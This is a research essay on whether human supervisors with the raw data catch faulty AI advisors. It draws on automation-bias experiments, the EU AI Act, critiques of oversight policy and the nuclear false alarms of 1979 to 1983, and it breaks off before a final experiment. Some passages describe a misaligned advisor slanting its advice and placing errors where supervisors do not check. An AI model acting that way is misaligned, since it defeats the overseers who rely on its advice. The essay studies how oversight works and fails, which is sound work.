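# Can a human supervisor with access to the raw data catch a failing AI advisor?

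## The argument that access to the raw data keeps the human in control

An AI advisor is a system that gives a person a recommendation, diagnosis, warning or finding and leaves the decision to that person. The supervisor is the person who receives the advice and has the authority to reject it. Radiologists use AI advisors to read scans, recruiters to rank applicants, and military staffs to select targets. Automated advisors existed before modern AI, such as cockpit computers that flag an engine fire and alarm panels that point plant operators to a failed pump. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people work with them.

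In most of these jobs the supervisor also has access to the raw data, meaning the original evidence before the advisor has interpreted it. For the radiologist that is the scan, for a lawyer it is the text of a judgment that an AI tool has cited, and for a missile-warning officer it is the radar returns. The raw data matter because advisors are sometimes wrong. A sensor can supply bad readings, someone can tamper with the software, or a case can be unlike anything in the model's training data. AI safety researchers also worry about a capable system with misaligned aims, which slants its advice to bring about an outcome its users do not want. Advice that is wrong for any of these reasons is corrupted advice.

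People who defend AI advisors often answer this worry by saying that the human can still check the advice against the raw data. The strongest version of this argument starts from the fact that advice does nothing until somebody acts on it, so a corrupted advisor has to get its error past a person who holds the original evidence. That evidence tends to contradict false claims. If no missiles are in the air, for example, the radar should show none, whatever the warning software reports. The supervisor does not have to know why the advice is wrong or how the model works, so the same check covers faults, sabotage and misaligned aims. She does not have to match the advisor's ability either, because confirming an answer usually takes less skill than finding it. A lawyer who would have needed a week to find the right precedent can read the cited case in ten minutes. And once the supervisor has caught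 one bad error, she will read the next recommendation more warily.

If all that holds, an advisor can only help. At worst, the supervisor ignores it and does as well as she would have done alone. Her unassisted baseline is how well she does on the same task with the raw data and no advice, and the argument implies that bad advice will not lower her performance below it. Experimenters can test this by giving one group the data and another group the same data plus a faulty advisor.

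### Who relies on the argument

*AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) applies this argument to nuclear early warning. Writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a policy group in Washington, Higgins accepts that AI could sort through satellite and sensor data faster than people can. The danger is a false alarm in a country whose leaders may have less than 20 minutes to decide whether to retaliate, so Higgins wants decision-makers to be "always able to check AI conclusions against other independent sources". Higgins also warns in the same paragraph that people who work with AI often stop monitoring it closely and hesitate to override it, and so does not treat access as sufficient.

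Those sources might not be fully independent. One of Higgins's suggestions is to run several AI algorithms trained on different data sets. Their own errors would probably differ, but they could still all raise the same false alarm if they relied on the same faulty satellite feed. A separate sensor, like the ones officers consulted in past nuclear false alarms, gives better protection.

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal version of the argument. Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment, education and migration control. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly and stop the system. They must also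 be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation, so a supervisor must be free to decide against the AI's advice.

The argument also needs the supervisor to have a way to reach the underlying evidence without going through the system, but nothing in the article requires a supplier to provide one. The closest provision is a rule on remote biometric identification, the matching of faces or other bodily features at a distance. It requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

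The drafters did foresee that supervisors might rely on the output. Suppliers must enable them to stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias, a term from psychology. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine what it means to put this term into a statute. They point out that the duty falls mainly on the supplier, although the workplace where people use the system also causes the bias. They also question whether a duty to enable awareness is the right approach, and suggest regulating the risk of automation bias directly instead.

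None of this binds suppliers yet. The high-risk duties were first due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU rules already regulate. Nobody can therefore observe whether Article 14 makes supervisors better at catching errors before the end of 2027.

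### Five conditions

"The human can still look" is short for several claims, and any of them can fail while the others hold. For the supervisor to stop a piece of corrupted advice:

1. the data must be independent of the advisor's failure;
2. the supervisor must look at them;
3. she must recognise that they contradict the advice;
4. she must trust her own reading over the advice;
5. she must be able to act in time.

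Independence is the easiest of these to overlook, because a supervisor can have plenty of data and still lack it. She has independent access only if she can get raw data that the advisor's failure has not also corrupted, filtered or selected. If a broken thermometer feeds both the diagnostic software and the nurse's screen, the reading the nurse sees will match the software's wrong advice.

Filtering is harder to notice than a broken instrument. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical hiring pipeline. Software extracts information from the résumés, converts it into numerical form, scores each applicant against the job description and produces a ranked shortlist, from which a human recruiter makes the final decision. A recruiter who carefully reads every résumé on the shortlist can spot a weak candidate who got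 on it, but not a strong one who was left off. She may well have permission to open the missing résumé, but nothing on her screen gives her a reason to. Punzi and colleagues add that a company building such a tool on another firm's language model may not get the technical information it needs from that firm, which makes meaningful oversight harder for the employer using the tool.

Checking the raw data takes time, and saving time was a large part of the advisor's purpose. Recognizing an error also takes skill, and a supervisor who could not have read the scan correctly by herself is unlikely to see that the software has misread it. She must also trust her own judgment. A doctor may see a shadow that the software has dismissed and conclude that a system with millions of scans behind it probably knows better. She will sometimes be right, so simply telling supervisors to believe their own eyes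 is poor advice. Finally, the supervisor must be able to act, which depends partly on how much time she has and partly on whether her employer really lets her use her formal authority.

Because the conditions form a chain, moderate losses at each link add up to a large one. Take an invented example with made-up figures. An advisor issues 1,000 corrupted recommendations, the raw data are independent of the failure every time, and there is always time to act. The supervisor checks 60% of the recommendations against the data. Of those checks, 70% reveal the error, and in 90% of the cases where she sees the error she overrides the advice. The number she catches is

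1,000 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 378.

Of the other 622, she never checked 400, checked 180 without seeing the problem, and saw the problem in 42 but followed the advice anyway. Each of the three percentages could describe a fairly conscientious professional. If she managed 90% at every step, she would still catch only 729.

If she acted on every error she recognised, she would catch 420 errors instead of 378. If she checked every recommendation and nothing else changed, she would catch 630. That figure is probably too high, because the 70% describes the recommendations she chose to check. If she checks the ones that look odd, the errors she leaves unchecked will be the more plausible ones, which she is likely to recognise less often. Tampering and misaligned aims make the problem worse, because an attacker or a misaligned advisor can place errors where she doesn't check, whereas a loose wire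 produces them regardless of what she checks. The example also assumes that her evidence is independent of the fault. If it came through the same broken channel in half the cases, she would catch 189 errors instead of 378.

### Why supervisors do not look, or look and do not see

The standard account of the middle of this chain comes from the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed the experiments on automated advisors in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They wanted to connect two bodies of research that had developed separately.

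Automation complacency is the reduced checking of an automated system because it has usually been right. In the typical case, an operator watches an automated process while doing other work by hand and misses the moment when the process fails. Parasuraman and Manzey count such monitoring as complacent only if it falls below some reasonable standard and performance suffers as a result. A sensible person with other work to do would glance less often at a machine that is nearly always right, so a missed failure does not by itself prove that the operator was careless.

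The other body of research concerned automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Researchers recognise it by two kinds of mistake. A supervisor makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the advisor did not report it, as when a pilot overlooks falling oil pressure that set off no alert. She makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice although other available evidence contradicts it, as when the pilot shuts down an engine because of a fire warning while every gauge for that engine reads normal. The argument from access mostly addresses commission errors, where the supervisor has advice to check. It applies less well to omission errors, because she has no particular reason to open the data when the advisor reports nothing.

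Earlier writers had explained automation bias chiefly as a shortcut in decision-making. People save effort, credit the machine with superior analysis, and feel less responsible when something else shares the task. Parasuraman and Manzey kept these explanations but made attention central. In their model, a person's potential for complacency depends on her traits and attitudes and on how reliable and consistent the system has been. When other tasks compete for her attention, she shifts it away from whatever the automation appears to be handling. She may then not look at the raw data at all, or she may look at the right display but think too little about what she sees to notice that it conflicts with the advice.

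Supervisors can look at the raw data without seeing the error in it, so recording whether they opened the file is not enough to secure oversight. The log would show that a check took place even if the check had no chance of finding the error.

Their model also contains a feedback loop. As long as the system is right, paying less attention has no bad consequences, and each uneventful day makes it easier for the supervisor to pay even less. Noticing a failure makes her more watchful, which supports the claim that supervisors learn from caught errors. But a very reliable advisor gives her few failures to learn from, and she learns nothing from those she misses. By this reasoning, the human check should be weakest when the advisor is excellent nearly all the time but, on rare occasions, badly wrong.

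Parasuraman and Manzey found both effects in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not remove complacency. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training or instructions did not reliably prevent it. If these findings carry over to AI advisors, Article 14's clause on awareness will do little by itself, since a supervisor can know about automation bias and still have her attention elsewhere. They may not carry over, because most of the experiments used simulated cockpits and control tasks with fairly simple automated advisors, and none involved a system that could generate a fluent written defense of its recommendation.

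### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring a human check that doesn't work can leave the public worse off than having no such rule. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about two disputed risk-scoring tools in the United States. Some of the policies, such as the EU's data protection regulation, restrict decisions made entirely by machines. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State permits some government uses of facial recognition as long as high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review".

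Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require. Second, because policymakers assume that people can, the presence of a human makes it acceptable for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that might otherwise have met more resistance. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the caseworker or judge who made the final decision. Green's examples include *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disagree with it.

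Many experiments support the first of Green's claims. The second is harder to establish because it depends on what agencies would have done without an oversight rule, which legal documents and court cases can illustrate but not measure. The objection is also stronger in some fields than in others. Many of the tools Green discusses predict human behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and no raw data exist on the day of the decision that could show such a prediction to be false. A judge who reads the whole file can disagree with the score, but she cannot show that it is wrong, as a radar operator can with a false missile warning.

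Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human oversight it plans works. The agency could switch the system on only after the public had reviewed and approved that report. Green does not propose removing the human and letting the algorithm decide.

Regulators reply that oversight works if the people who do it have the time, competence and authority they need. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU institutions, made this case in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (September 2025). It adopts four necessary conditions from Sterz and colleagues' *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). The operator needs a technical means to intervene, access to the information needed to evaluate the system's decisions, agency (a real ability to override them) and "fitting intentions", meaning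 that she is actually trying to prevent harm. The EDPS adds training, expertise in the subject and enough time for review.

Two of its cases show what happens when such conditions are missing. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia, staff of the Robodebt scheme were responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. They had the power to object and, in the EDPS's judgement, the understanding to do so. But their employer did not want them to look closely and set targets that rewarded volume, and many passed the notices on without a proper review.

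The EDPS proposes several practical measures. Trainers can show operators real examples of the system failing, which research suggests can reduce automation bias. Where time allows, an organisation can require the supervisor to record her own judgement before she sees the advice, a technique called cognitive forcing. Two people can assess the same case in parallel without knowing each other's answer. Another model comes from airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable moments, so that screeners keep finding something and learn at once what they missed.

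Each of these measures helps the supervisor look, recognise a failure or act on it. Independence gets the least support. The EDPS wants operators to have the relevant information, but its four conditions do not require that the information reach them by a route outside the system under review. The EDPS concedes much of Green's larger point. It accepts that oversight alone cannot repair a system with inherent flaws, and that relying on oversight as the last safeguard risks legitimising defective systems. Like Green, it recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment.

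The two sides still disagree about whether ordinary workplaces can meet the conditions, and the usual statistics do not settle the question. The EDPS mentions an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is equally compatible with officers who never think for themselves and with careful officers using a tool that is right 95% of the time. To distinguish the two, an auditor would have to find the cases in which the recommendation was wrong and count how many the officers overrode.

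## Nuclear false alarms that officers checked against the sensors

Missile warning is one of the few fields in which an auditor can count how many false warnings officers caught. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear attack on the United States, so every warning of one has been wrong. Declassified records show that officers rejected all the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, largely because the sensors showed nothing. This is the best historical case for the argument that a supervisor with access to the raw data can catch a failing advisor.

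The automated advisor was the computer system of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Two US senators investigated the alarms and traced how the data reached the command posts (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*). The four main posts were NORAD's own, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, a backup site in Maryland, and one at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. Infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which look for missiles fired from submarines, sent their data straight to all four. NORAD's computers also analysed the data and sent the results to the other three. An officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays of a possible submarine attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD. The remaining radars reported only to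 NORAD, so the other posts had to rely on NORAD's analysis for those.

### The test scenario of November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at the command posts showed a Soviet strike of 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. A test scenario simulating a Soviet attack had got into the live warning system. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might be human error, computer error or both. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) recounts that NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money. After the alarm, it got a separate test facility for $16 million.

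Because the scenario was realistic, officers at NORAD could not tell from the display alone that it was false. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, described how they found out in a memorandum to President Carter, which is included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed on their direct lines that the sensor data did not match the warning, and officers at NORAD began to notice at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although the warning display showed more than 200 on their way. Brown's mention that the sensors were working matters because a broken radar would also have detected no missiles.

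Brown said it took under six minutes to reach a firm conclusion. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. Both figures are well below the roughly 30 minutes a missile takes to arrive from the Soviet Union. But one American radar system of the period gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines near the coast, so the check might have used up all the warning time.

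Some aircraft were in the air before the check was complete. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Brown wrote that no American nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert, and the State Department gave NATO allies the same assurance in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979). The MIT analyst Geoffrey Forden reports in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles did receive a preliminary warning. Both accounts can be true, since crews can receive a warning without changing their alert level.

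The sensors were probably not the officers' only reason for doubt. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some early scepticism to the fairly calm relations with Moscow that week. Nobody knows how the same officers would have read the same screens during a crisis.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

The alarms of 1980 were easier to recognise as false. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May the error lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it.

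At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles from submarines, and seconds later it showed 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, where officers had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Brown gave Carter the rest of the timeline in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles from submarines, and shortly afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes.

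Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had judged the data false within minutes because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts had different numbers. In *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, Budura (1980) also recorded that there were no sensor detections and nothing on the direct line from Pave Paws. NORAD's own screen showed none of the false data because it was fed by another route. That helped NORAD reassure the other posts, but its officers couldn't see what their equipment was sending out.

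*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on the russianforces.org blog, points out that accounts of that night differ on some points. For example, Forden writes that Minuteman crews received preliminary launch warnings, which Brown's timeline omits. All the accounts agree that the sensors showed nothing.

The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because its crew was following the routine for a high-level warning conference. It stayed up for several hours. SAC's duty officer had started the bombers' engines because he was instructed to alert the force on any indication of attack. He had the direct sensor data in front of him but was not allowed to wait for them before acting. After June, SAC told its duty officers to compare the two sources before alerting the force under most conditions.

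NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the error came back. SAC started its engines again. Engineers had installed a program to catch this error, but it failed. The officers caught the error instead, although it took 17 minutes to end the alert.

The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis" (GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981)). Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war. Both judgments can be true, because a false alarm can frighten the other side without leading to a launch. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written to Carter after the November alarm, calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger". The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the outcome depended partly on luck, since a Soviet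 missile test at the same moment or a period of serious tension could have made officers more nervous.

The record is also biased towards successful checks, because a complete failure might have started a nuclear war and left no Senate report. These officers also had unusually good practice at doubting their screens. Hart and Goldwater report that command posts held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America in the 18 months to the end of June 1980, or about eight a month.

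### What Petrov knew in September 1983

In the American cases the sensors were right and the computers and message equipment were at fault, but on 26 September 1983 the sensor data themselves were misleading. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker where the Soviet Union monitored its new early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight the system reported the launch of an American Minuteman missile, and then four more.

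The cause was almost certainly sunlight reflected from clouds. Soviet designers had placed the satellites to view the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would absorb most of the light reflected from clouds. But according to an analysis at armscontrol.ru, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields could line up near the autumn equinox so that high clouds acted like mirrors, sending far more light towards the satellite than the designers had allowed for. Checking the raw satellite data would have helped Petrov little, because the bright spots were really there.

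He did have some independent evidence. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled that a group of satellite radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, though they were only a support service. Ground-based radar also showed nothing, but according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, it could have detected missiles only some minutes later. When he had to decide, he should have expected an empty radar screen whether or not the Americans had attacked, so it was very weak evidence. The officers in Colorado and Nebraska were in a much better position because their satellites should already have shown any launches.

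Petrov therefore relied mainly on background judgement. He doubted the new satellite system, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. This was sensible because his superiors had repeatedly told him to expect a massive strike. But the same reasoning would have led him to believe the false alarm in Colorado in November 1979, when the screens showed a massive strike. Forden similarly argues that Moscow might have fired if the glint had produced hundreds of false launches instead of five.

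According to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), Petrov insisted to the end of his life that he had acted more on gut feeling than on logic, and he said he had told himself that he would not be the cause of a third world war. An officer with that resolve might also have held back a true warning. His case is evidence that a human may refuse to act on a warning he cannot check. Refusing is fortunate when the warning is false, but it gives him no way to tell false warnings from true ones. The case is therefore weaker evidence that a human will catch the machine's mistake, although people often cite it as proof of that.

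### Why two kinds of sensor are safer than one

Petrov lacked timely confirmation from a different kind of sensor. American officers confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, a practice they call dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, while radars bounce radio waves off the missile itself. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble that heat, but a radar would detect no missile.

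Satellites can also expose a false alarm from radar. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told the national security adviser that on 3 October 1979 one of three radars on the American west coast had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit, a real object on a plausible path but with no burning motor for a satellite to detect. In January 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to consult his commanders. Forden is fairly confident that Russia's satellites reassured Yeltsin by showing no launches from the American missile fields, although this is an inference from the satellites' coverage at the time.

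Checking a second kind of sensor can catch many false alarms. Suppose the satellites and the radars each give a false sign of attack on one day in 100. If the causes are unrelated, both will do so on the same day about once in 10,000 days, or once in 27 years. A second satellite of the same type would help much less, because the same sunlight could affect both. The Soviet Union later put satellites into a different orbit to get a second viewing angle. This protected against glint in particular, but the system still relied on detecting the light of a launch.

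Using sensors that rely on different physics does not help if they share a computer. The Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980) describes a test in March 1980 in which the computer at a Pave Paws radar matched a simulated target to a real one and passed it to NORAD. Officers recognised the mistake at once. But Pave Paws was one of the two sources with a direct line to every command post, so a computer had already processed even the data that officers used to check NORAD's computers.

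Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning also leaves a commander less time to decide, because the radars that watch for land-based missiles detect them several minutes after the satellites do. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, argued that confirmation rules weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans began to include the option of launching while an attack was on its way.

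### What changes when AI combines the sensors

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one assessment. It is an obvious job for AI, and in most settings a good one, because weak signals that mean little separately can be convincing together. In nuclear warning, however, fusion can remove the disagreement that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. If SAC's duty officer had received a single figure, such as a 97% chance of attack, instead of two displays, she could not have seen that the whole figure came from NORAD's message line and none of it from the satellites or radars.

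Fusion also means that one fault can corrupt the data from both sensors. In the example above, satellites and radars gave a false sign of attack together once in 27 years. Suppose both feeds now pass through one AI program that is ten times as reliable as either sensor, producing matching false signs of attack in both feeds on one day in 1,000. The officer will then face a false alarm that both sensors seem to confirm about 11 times in 10,000 days, or once every two and a half years. Opening the separate satellite and radar displays will not help her if the program has processed those as well.

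Sensors can also lose their independence in a subtler way, when one sensor's report changes how the software reads another. After a satellite alarm, a program might sensibly lower the threshold for counting a faint radar echo as a missile. If the alarm was false, some of the radar "confirmations" that follow will result from the satellite's error. Even an officer allowed to see everything may then lack independent evidence for checking the alarm.

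In one of the repairs of June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer that sent all the command posts the same information. This was reasonable because their different displays had caused some of the confusion, but those differences had also been one of the three clues that the alarm was false. A fault in the backup computer could have shown every post the same false attack. Other repairs kept the sources separate. NORAD installed a display of its own outgoing messages, and the command posts kept a voice line open to compare what they saw. An AI system could likewise add its assessment to the direct sensor lines without replacing them.

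AI could well expose false alarms, in addition to sorting the data faster as Higgins hopes. The 1983 glint depended on the positions of the sun, the satellite and the missile fields. A computer can calculate these in advance, so software could have alerted Petrov that his satellite was likely to pick up a reflection. In June 1980, a program that compared the reported impacts with reports of actual explosions would have found no explosions to match the 220 missiles. Neither check would have needed especially advanced AI.

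The program that engineers installed after 3 June to catch one known error missed it three days later. An AI model would also be hard to train, because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack. It would have to learn what one looks like largely from simulations, and the false alarm of November 1979 was a simulation. Shown only the warning display, such a model might have been more certain than the officers that the attack was real. A system that dismisses false alarms can also dismiss a real one. Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real attack.

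AI could also leave more time to decide, but only up to a point. In November 1979, officers noticed the discrepancy in about a minute and needed several more to settle the matter. Software could have shown them the conflicting displays side by side immediately. In Petrov's case, however, it could not have made the radars detect missiles that were still below the horizon. Leaders might not spend the saved minutes on checking, since they could just as well use them to plan for a faster launch.

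Whether an officer can check the AI depends largely on what it gives her. If it reports that the radars have found none of the 200 missiles on the warning display, she can confirm that by looking at a direct feed or telephoning the radar site. If it gives her a probability based on thousands of weak signals, she can't verify it in 20 minutes, and perhaps not in a week.

Officers in 1980 dealt with a possible threat about twice a week. If an AI got rid of nearly all the false alarms, their successors might go years without a possible threat, and according to Parasuraman and Manzey, people check least in those conditions. Missile warning centres can hardly copy the fictional threats that keep airport screeners alert, because a fictional attack on a live screen caused the false alarm of November 1979.

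## Pilots and plant operators with working gauges and a faulty automated advisor

The officers who rejected the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 had working sensors and checked them. A few real alarms cannot show how often people in that position would miss the error, because nobody could rerun the same night with other officers or without the faulty computer. In a laboratory, psychologists can plant an error in the advice, make sure the gauges are right, and count how many people follow the advice anyway. They can also measure how well people perform without the advisor.

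Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka in the United States and Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin did much of this work. In their main experiments, the supervisor could check raw readings that were correct and contradicted the advice. A supervisor who followed the advice anyway had not checked the readings, had checked them but missed the contradiction, or had noticed it but trusted the machine more.

### Students who knew that the gauges were right

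Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flying task with an automated advisor to people who did it without one. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, says that each of 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. The students also had to press one button whenever a gauge went into its red zone and another whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

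Half the students had only the gauges and the map to watch. The other half also had a monitoring aid, which displayed a message when something needed a response and recommended what to do. Of the 100 events in the experiment, the aid failed to announce six and gave instructions that conflicted with the gauges or the map on six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the other instruments were 100% accurate, so the students knew to trust the instruments over the aid when the two conflicted.

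Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, the unaided students missed an average of 0.18 and the aided students missed 2.44, or about 41%, though elsewhere in her report Skitka puts the aided students' misses at 35%. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Skitka gives no separate figure for the unaided students on the six events with false instructions, but judging by her totals, they got practically all of them right.

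The faulty aid thus pushed the students far below their unassisted baseline, even though they had perfect gauges on the same screen.

The aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. The aid raised their success rate by about 13 percentage points on the 88 events it got right and lowered it by about 52 points on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would stop improving the total once it failed on about one event in five. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the lower success rate on the 12 events as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits.

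That calculation weights every event equally. In a real cockpit, a missed radio call usually does little harm, while shutting down a healthy engine can do a great deal. An airline that measured only average performance would see a real improvement and could overlook that its pilots had become worse at catching the rare serious error.

The students followed most of the aid's false instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of the false instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

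### Professional pilots

Students in a psychology laboratory have little experience and little at stake, so it matters whether professionals do the same. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of computerised airliners fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, including one false warning of an engine fire. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. An investigator should therefore be cautious when a pilot says she checked the instruments and found they agreed with the warning, because she may sincerely remember it that way even if it didn't happen.

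Bad advice can also make pilots perform worse than they would without an advisor. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on either the wings or the tail. An automated advisor improved their decisions when it was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots without one, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong advice hurt their performance more when the advisor recommended a response than when it only reported where the ice was.

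### Whether a second person, training or accountability helps

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka tested this arrangement with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. The co-pilot had some arithmetic to do but shared responsibility for watching the instruments. Across the experiment, crews followed an average of 3.25 of six false instructions, and pairs did no better than students who worked alone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same result in the published version.

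If two people checked independently and each missed 54% of the false instructions, both would miss only about 29%. The pairs missed far more. Both students saw the same message on the same screen, so whatever drew one away from the gauges probably drew the other away too. Because only the pilot pressed the buttons, a co-pilot who noticed a problem also had to speak up in time. Skitka also cites research on social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task.

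Showing half the crews the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid made no difference. Training had a clearer effect. Crews with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of the six false instructions. Crews told that they *must* verify each instruction followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group, taught about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, followed 2.59.

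This gives some support to the EU AI Act's requirement that suppliers make overseers aware of automation bias. Awareness cut commission errors by about a third. But the trained crews still followed 43% of the false instructions, and they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce as untrained crews did. The training had taught them to keep monitoring the instruments without a prompt, but apparently they did not continue to do so.

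The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues told some of their pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the feeling may not have caused the checking, since a conscientious pilot would probably both feel accountable and check her instruments. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites a separate experiment by Skitka's group in which people who were responsible for their overall performance checked more and made better decisions. Professional pilots may have less room to improve because they already answer for their decisions every working day.

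### Whether people trust the computer more than the gauges

Skitka's students had the gauges in view throughout, so the experiment could not show whether those who followed a false instruction had checked the gauges. They may have seen the contradiction and believed the computer anyway. To test this, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which they were flying a twin-engine plane, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students made 18 choices, each with different figures for how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

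When the two sources were equally reliable, the students showed no preference for the computer. They averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer). When one source was more reliable, most students followed it. Since students who had both readings in writing weighed them sensibly, Skitka concluded that people in the earlier experiments had probably failed to check the gauges.

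The students showed a different bias in two further scenarios. One source indicated that action was needed, such as shutting down a nuclear reactor, and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. The students tended to favor whichever source indicated that action was needed, whether it was the computer or the gauges. This can be reasonable, because an unnecessary shutdown does less harm than a release of radioactivity. But it also makes people more likely to believe a false alarm from the computer when the gauges correctly read normal.

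Every student had to read both sources in the written scenarios, so the scenarios cannot distinguish a person who never looks at a gauge from one who looks at it but takes nothing in. Telling them apart requires a record of what each person looked at.

### An experiment that recorded every check

Manzey's group used a task in which each check left a trace. The operator supervises the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, which normally controls the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself. When a part fails, the task runs as follows:

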